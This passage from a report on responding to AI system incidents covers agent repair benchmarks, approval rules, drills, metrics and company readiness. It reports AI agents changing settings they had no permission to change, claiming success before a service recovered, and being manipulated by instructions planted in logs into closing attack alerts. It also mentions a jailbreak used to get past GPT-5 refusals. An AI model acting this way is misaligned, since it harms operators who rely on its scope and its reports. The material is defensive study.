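A correct diagnosis often doesn't lead to a correct repair. For *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) created 302 failures in a demonstration online shop. In their July results, the strongest systems named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases but chose a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. For example, some faults were in the system that lets services find one another's addresses, so restarting the affected service would not have fixed them.

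*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) is the most demanding test of live repair. It gave AI agents an hour to repair each of 20 faults in running applications. A repair counted only if the service recovered under continuing traffic, the change lasted, and the agent stayed within its permitted scope. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 64.3% of the time.

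Across all models, the agents made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes. They had more trouble stopping at the right time. Agents made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but only 59% of those attempts passed. Some agents reported success before the service had recovered, while others kept making changes and broke something. Giving models more time to reason raised the average score only from 39.2% to 43.8% and more than doubled the cost.

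Fu and colleagues give no human score for the same tasks. They cite DBA-Bench, a 2026 database test in which human experts safely repaired 93.4% of failures and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. The tests are too different to compare 64.3% with 93.4%, but people are probably still much better at making repairs safely.

Other researchers have tried to improve the plan before anyone carries it out. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) describes a small model that proposes several actions and estimates how much each would shorten recovery. An action counts as "hallucinated" if it brings recovery no closer. But if the model's diagnosis of the incident is wrong, its estimates may be wrong too.

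*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) adds an outside check. If the proposed actions are inconsistent with the system's constraints or the model's own predictions, the planner withholds them and can test them in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the system. On four public datasets, this shortened recovery by up to 30% compared with leading models. The result is promising, but it doesn't come from live incidents.

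### Risks of an AI responder

**An AI responder may disrupt a healthy service.** Researchers have seen this mistake in tests, which don't measure how often it happens in companies. In 448 of the 1,948 failures that Fu and colleagues analysed, the agent changed a setting it had no permission to change. In at least 261 of those, the setting was in a different part of the system from the fault. Fu and colleagues also cite a study in which coding agents with vague instructions overstepped their limits in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. This is another reason to set limits through permissions instead of instructions.

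**An attacker may manipulate an AI responder through the logs it reads.** Logs often contain text typed by outsiders, so *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that AI systems should treat them as untrusted. *LogJack* (2026) reports that input filters from Amazon, Google and Microsoft missed instructions planted in logs. In Canale's tests, direct instructions rarely worked, but plausible excuses for the attacker's behaviour did. An attacker who could keep trying got Gemini 4 to close 17% of the attack cases it would otherwise have kept open, and a cheaper Gemini model to close 56%.

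**A provider's safeguards may block the work**, as happened to Hugging Face during a real incident. GPT-5 also returned policy errors on Jajodia and colleagues' forensic material, and they finished the test only by using a jailbreak. Fu and colleagues met occasional refusals even on ordinary repair tasks. Retrying usually worked, but during an attack each retry causes delay.

**The responder and the failing system may share a weakness.** If hidden text can manipulate a company's chatbot, it may also manipulate a responder built on the same model. This risk is mostly theoretical so far, because none of these studies paired a responder with a failing system that ran on the same model.

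Indirect evidence suggests that using a different model for the response is sensible but may not be enough. Tsegai and colleagues' five designs all used GPT-4.1, and all five missed the same 26 attack alerts. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have missed only about nine in common. Some of those alerts may be hard for any model, though. Kim, Yun and Lee (2026) sorted the mistakes of five models on OpenRCA into 12 types, and according to Gopal and Krishnan, the main types persisted in both weaker and stronger models. Separate roles help even with one model, since Tsegai and colleagues' judge corrected 31 wrong decisions and reversed no right ones.

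### A rule for automatic action

These results support letting AI act alone when an action is narrow, causes little disruption and is easy to undo, and requiring a person's approval when it is broad or irreversible.

| AI can do this alone | A person approves this first |
|---|---|
| Pass an alert to an analyst | Close an alert with a high risk score |
| Copy logs to safe storage | Wipe a server or an agent's memory |
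| Hide one document from a chatbot | Delete the document |
| Pause one tool for 30 minutes | Stop the whole service |
| Draft a repair and test it on a copy | Install the repair, or restart a stopped agent |

Suppose the engineer on call for the retailer's refund agent needs 30 minutes to respond. At the costs given earlier, pausing the refund tool for that long costs $300 and saves $900 if the tool is the problem. Pausing it automatically therefore saves money on average if the diagnosis has more than a one in three chance of being right. Stopping the whole agent for half an hour costs $2,500, more than the bad refunds would, so that decision should wait for the engineer.

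Each automatic action also needs an end time, a message to a person, and a check by separate software that the harm has stopped. The number of automatic pauses should be capped too, because an attacker who can influence the logs might otherwise trigger pause after pause until the shop can't operate. After perhaps three pauses in a night, a person should have to look at what is causing them.

Now suppose that at three in the morning the refund agent begins copying customers' payment details to an outside address, at 2,000 records a minute. The agent is using several tools, so only stopping it completely will end the copying. The engineer needs 20 minutes to wake up, log in and understand the alert, and by then the agent has copied 40,000 records.

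The rule is wrong here because it requires approval on the grounds that a full stop is wide, without accounting for the irreversible harm of waiting. The shop can restart its agent after 20 minutes, at a cost of about $1,700 even at daytime prices, but it can't get the stolen records back.

The rule therefore needs an exception. A system may make a wide stop automatically if waiting could cause serious, irreversible harm, the stop itself is easy to reverse, and a fallback is ready. A person still approves the stop, but in advance, by setting the trigger.

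That trigger should be a simple count, such as more than 100 payment records in a minute, rather than an AI's opinion, because an attacker may be able to mislead an AI with a plausible excuse, which would have no effect on a count. In this case the count would reach its limit in about three seconds. One false stop a week would cost about $87,000 a year, which is worth paying if the trigger prevents a $30 million theft that has more than a 0.3% chance of happening each year. An attacker who copied records slowly could stay below the limit, so the shop would still need an AI or a person to look for less obvious signs.

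The exception doesn't cover an agent that dispatches ambulances unless human dispatchers can take over at once. For such a service, engineers would have to build a narrower switch beforehand, such as one that blocks outgoing copies of patient records without stopping dispatch.

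## How can an organisation tell whether its response would work?

A switch meant to stop an agent within seconds may lack the permission it needs, and nobody will discover that by reading the response plan. This is why Nimura writes, "A response plan is not enough", in the Japan AI Safety Institute's workshop slides, and why the institute's idea of a response "posture" requires functions that are "actually operating".

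A plan usually depends on several steps that must all work. Suppose a retailer's plan has six: a monitor raises an alert, the duty engineer answers, the logs show the fault, the switch works, staff take over and the old version loads. If each step independently has a 90% chance of working, the plan has only about a 53% chance. A manager who reviewed each step separately might find nothing wrong. The odds also get worse as staff leave, credentials expire and suppliers withdraw old models.

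### Tabletop exercises, live drills and recreated incidents

| Test | What people do | What it can reveal | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through their decisions in an invented incident | Nobody knows who may stop the system, or two teams each expect the other to call the supplier | Whether any switch, log or backup works |
| Live drill | Actually roll back a model or shut down an agent | The old version no longer runs, or the job takes a day instead of an hour | Whether anyone would have noticed a real fault |
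| Recreated incident | Reproduce a past failure where the system normally works | Whether monitors catch the failure and the logs lead to its cause | New kinds of failure |

In-Q-Tel's tabletop sessions take 60 minutes. Brennen describes one in which a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool that people are using to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The participants have no intruder to remove, but they have to decide what to tell the people relying on the tool before anyone knows how often it is wrong.

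In June 2024 CISA ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts spent four hours on a simulated attack involving an AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the exercise helped CISA and the companies learn whom to contact at each other's organisations. This gain is modest but useful, because OpenAI and Hugging Face spoke during the July 2026 incident without realising that they were investigating the same event. A second exercise tested a draft of CISA's AI playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

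The June exercise left out harm such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, because its scope, quoted in SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, was limited to security incidents. Tabletop exercises also make technical work look easy. A participant can say in seconds that they would roll back a model, but OpenAI's full rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours.

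In a live drill, engineers carry out the rollback or shutdown and time it. They can practise on an isolated copy first, then on a small share of real traffic at a quiet hour. A rollback succeeds only if the old version works with the current tools, documents and permissions. After a shutdown, someone should search for anything still running. OpenAI found another version of its withdrawn model six days after it believed it had stopped every version. A company that relies on backups should also restore one to a separate system, since an untested backup may be unusable.

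A drill that engineers expect during working hours is poor evidence of how they would respond at five on a Sunday morning, so some drills should be unannounced and at night. One successful drill isn't enough either, because a procedure that fails one time in five still has about a 41% chance of passing four quarterly drills in a row.

Nimura proposes "incident-based evaluation", which would recreate a real incident and check whether the system is ready to detect, analyse, contain and recover from it. Nimura considers it insufficient to rerun a model's pre-release tests on the live system, because those tests assume fixed conditions. UK AISI's replay of the Mythos 5 attack used a similar idea to study the model's behaviour, while J-AISI wants to evaluate the response.

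An organisation could test its response by recreating a past incident, though Nimura gives no procedure for this. It could use its incident records to rebuild the documents, memory, permissions and model version involved, put the original fault back, and watch what its monitors and staff do. If the fault is a false document, only test accounts should be able to retrieve it, so that it doesn't reach a real customer. An agent in the test should have access only to dummy payment and shipping services.

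The company will probably have improved its defences against that incident, so a good result may show only that it can handle a repeat. Moving the fault to a different document and changing its wording would make the test more informative.

### An exercise for a call centre

J-AISI's fictional scenario, in which a call-centre AI falsely promises free returns, makes a good exercise because it requires detection, containment and recovery. In the version below, the organisers plant a malicious instruction in an FAQ entry that only test accounts can reach. They hold 40 test conversations, and the AI makes the false promise in 25 of them. The responders know an exercise will happen this month, but not when.

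| Time | Event | Decision | The team passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:30 | The test conversations begin | Does anything look wrong? | Someone notices by 14:00 without help |
| 14:00 | A test customer asks for the free return that the AI promised | Should the clerk escalate? | By 14:15 the complaint reaches someone who may stop the AI |
| 14:15 | The incident commander doesn't answer the phone | Who takes over, and what should they stop? | By 14:30 a deputy has sent returns questions to staff, and the AI still answers other questions |
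| 14:30 | The developer says its model is working normally | Where should the team look next? | By 15:00 the team has found the FAQ entry and saved a copy before removing it |
| 15:00 | The newest backup contains the same instruction | Which version should the team restore? | The team checks the backup before using it |
| 15:30 | The legal staff ask who received the promise | How can the team find them? | The team lists all 25 conversations and no others |
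| 16:00 | A manager wants the AI back in service | Is there enough evidence that the repair worked? | Nobody restores the AI until it passes tests that the company chose beforehand |

If someone notices the fault early, the organisers skip the complaint and bring the later events forward. They should tell only a few people the date, ask someone outside the response team to score the exercise, and agree on a phrase that ends it if a real incident begins.

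An overall mark would mislead, because a team could pass six of seven steps and still have nobody who can stop the AI. It is better to give each failed step an owner and a deadline, then repeat that step within a month.

### Measuring the response

| Measure | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The harm begins | A person or monitor recognises that something is wrong |
| Time to escalate | Someone detects the problem | A person with authority to stop the system knows about it |
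| Time to contain | Someone detects the problem | The harm stops |
| Time to restore | The harm stops | The repaired service has passed its tests and is back in normal use |

Another useful measure is the share of incidents for which the team can establish from its records what happened, why, and who was affected. A company that can do this for eight incidents out of ten should find out which records were missing for the other two.

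Containment time is easy to misread because it leaves out the time before detection. Suppose two retailers have the faulty refund agent described earlier, which costs each of them $1,800 an hour.

| | Retailer A | Retailer B |
|---|---|---|
| The fault begins | Monday 09:00 | Monday 09:00 |
| Someone notices | Thursday 09:00 | Monday 10:00 |
| Someone with authority knows | Thursday 09:05 | Monday 11:00 |
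| The bad refunds stop | Thursday 09:20 | Monday 13:00 |
| **Time to contain** | **20 minutes** | **3 hours** |
| Total duration of the harm | 72 hours 20 minutes | 4 hours |
| Loss | $130,200 | $7,200 |

Retailer A lost 18 times as much money even though it contained the fault nine times as fast. An incident report should therefore give the total duration of the harm alongside the containment time. In July 2026, OpenAI began stopping its tests about five and a half hours after the alert, but more than eight days after the break-in.

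Averages can also hide late detection. If a company detects nine faults within five minutes and a tenth after three days, its median detection time is at most five minutes, so it should also report the slowest case. Staff who are rewarded for fast containment may delay declaring an incident until they are ready to stop it. The company should therefore measure containment time from the first relevant alert or complaint in the records, even if someone dismissed it at the time.

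A company cannot measure detection time for incidents it never detects. Exercises help because the organisers know how many faults they planted and can count the ones that were missed.

### Metrics for intruders who use AI

Abid and Nanda (2025), in *Quantifying AI Impact in Post-Compromise Incident Response*, propose five further metrics. They focus mainly on intruders who use a company's own AI tools after gaining access, and they apply the metrics to two invented cases. In one, a thief with a stolen password uses Microsoft's Copilot to write 45 phishing emails in the name of a company's finance chief. In the other, a former contractor who still has access to a law firm's systems uses Google's Gemini to process more than 200 sensitive documents.

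| Metric | Definition | "Good" | Phishing case | Contractor case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-AI-Leverage | Time from first access to the first malicious use of AI | Under 30 minutes | 18 minutes (Good) | 210 minutes (Poor) |
| AI Amplification Ratio | Attacker's actions that used AI ÷ all the attacker's actions | 1 or less | 0.75 (Good) | 0.89 (Good) |
| Detection Coverage | AI-related actions that the company logged or flagged ÷ all such actions | At least 80% | 44.4% (Poor) | 50% (Poor) |
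| Containment Latency | Time from detection to cutting off the attacker's AI access | 10 minutes or less | 65 minutes (Poor) | 22 minutes (Moderate) |
| Forensic Coverage Score | Records that investigators could retrieve ÷ records they needed | At least 80% | 30% (Poor) | 75.3% (Moderate) |

None of the five metrics measures how long detection took. The law firm's containment is rated "Moderate" even though the contractor's activity goes unnoticed for 18 hours. On Abid and Nanda's own scale, it should be rated "Poor", because containment took more than 20 minutes.

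The amplification ratio has a more basic fault. It is a share, so it can't exceed 1, but the "Moderate" band starts above 1. Even an attack in which AI carried out every action would rate "Good".

Under Time-to-AI-Leverage, fast attackers score "Good" on the grounds that they are noisier and easier to detect. In the phishing case, the company notices only 40 minutes after the AI activity begins, because of a login from an unusual place. Time-to-AI-Leverage mostly describes the attacker's habits, so it is a poor guide to the quality of the response.

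Detection coverage and forensic coverage are measures worth keeping. During a real attack, the team can't calculate detection coverage reliably because nobody knows how many actions went unseen. An exercise solves this problem because the organisers have a complete list of the actions.

Forensic coverage gives a company a simple way to check its logs, but Abid and Nanda leave retrieved documents out of their minimum set of records. The shop whose chatbot promised free returns could score 100% on that set and still have no record pointing to the old Christmas promotion. A company should add the records that its own system needs, and treat the loss of any essential record as a failure, whatever its coverage score.

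The simulations provide little support for the metrics because Abid and Nanda invented both scenarios, including the numbers. The results show how to calculate the scores, but not whether companies with better scores suffer less harm. Abid and Nanda acknowledge that their thresholds come from expert judgement and still need testing against real data.

### What AI companies say about their readiness

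The Future of Life Institute asks leading AI companies which of five emergency measures they have:

- the ability to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours, including copies used inside the company, with a successful test in the past year
- the ability to quickly restrict a model's capabilities worldwide, such as web browsing, also with a recent test
- at least one full live emergency drill in the past year
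- a written plan with a threshold for triggering it, a named commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
- a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies about particular risks, such as biological or cyber threats

Z.ai claimed all five in both the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June. OpenAI selected none in either edition and described its arrangements in its own words.

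| Company | Answer in the 2026 edition | What it has publicly demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Claims all five measures | Its answer includes no dates, timings or test results |
| OpenAI | Says it can roll back and restrict models worldwide, and has response plans and on-call staff | It rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, in about 24 hours |
| Anthropic | Refers to its published policies | It reversed several faulty changes to Claude in 2025 and 2026 |
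| Google DeepMind, Meta | No answer to this question appears | Not assessed here |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | Did not complete the survey | Not assessed here |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) confirms that the last four companies did not respond. Their readiness is therefore unknown, since a company can have a good response team and still ignore a questionnaire.

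OpenAI's example is stronger evidence than ticking a box, because it was a real rollback of a widely used product. But the rollback took twice as long as the institute's 12-hour limit, and by June 2026 it was more than a year old, so it would not count as a recent test. OpenAI's answer barely changed between editions, except that "within the last year" became "last year".

The same answer mentions escalation thresholds and on-call rotations. Less than four weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test with the unsanctioned message board continue. The answer may well have been accurate, particularly about OpenAI's public products, but the structure it described didn't work when the company needed it to stop a test.

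Z.ai's claims go further than OpenAI's but are harder to assess. The expert reviewers credited the company with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", but to judge how meaningful, outsiders would need at least the date of the drill, the scenario and the time each step took. Z.ai's response also can't be fully "global", because the company publishes the weights of models such as GLM-5.2 and can't roll back the copies that other people run.

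Evidence about ordinary companies is even thinner. Brennen says that few organisations are prepared for AI failures but gives no figures, and In-Q-Tel promotes its own guidebook as a remedy. The Japan AI Safety Institute cites a 2024 survey of small and medium-sized Japanese firms, in which few had made emergency arrangements for security incidents. The survey covered security in general, and it seems unlikely that many more firms had prepared for AI failures.

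Organisations are probably getting more chances to see whether their response works in a real incident. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. More thorough reporting could explain some of that rise, and the count doesn't measure how well anyone responded.

### Whether exercises improve real responses

Participants often find exercises useful, as they did at CISA's in 2024, but that doesn't show that they will respond better to an incident. Evidence from cybersecurity is suggestive at best. In its 2022 report on data breaches, IBM, which sells incident response services, put the average cost at $3.26 million for organisations with a response team and a regularly tested plan, and $5.92 million for those with neither. Organisations that test their plans may also have better monitoring and larger security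 budgets, so we can't tell from the difference how much the testing itself saved.

Medicine has better evidence, because hospitals can count injuries before and after training. In 2008 Draycott, Crofts and colleagues reported on a hospital in Bristol that made all its maternity staff practise for shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. The share of babies injured in these births fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. Other improvements at the hospital may have contributed, but a fall of that size makes it plausible that practice helped.

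An emergency exercise can identify problems that remain unsolved when a real disaster happens. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana rehearsed their response to Pam, an invented hurricane that flooded New Orleans and stranded many residents. They correctly identified many of the problems, but they had still not finished the plans they began at the exercise when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005, and some residents still had no transport out.

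The Bristol result probably applies best to tasks that stay much the same each time, such as reaching a deputy, revoking a credential or rolling back a model. Staff can practise these physically and see at once whether they have succeeded. It applies less well to unfamiliar behaviour, such as agents leaving one another notes, where the hard part is recognising the emergency. AI systems also change much faster than childbirth. A rollback that worked in March may fail in June because a tool has changed, so a company should repeat the drill after every major change to its model, tools or suppliers.
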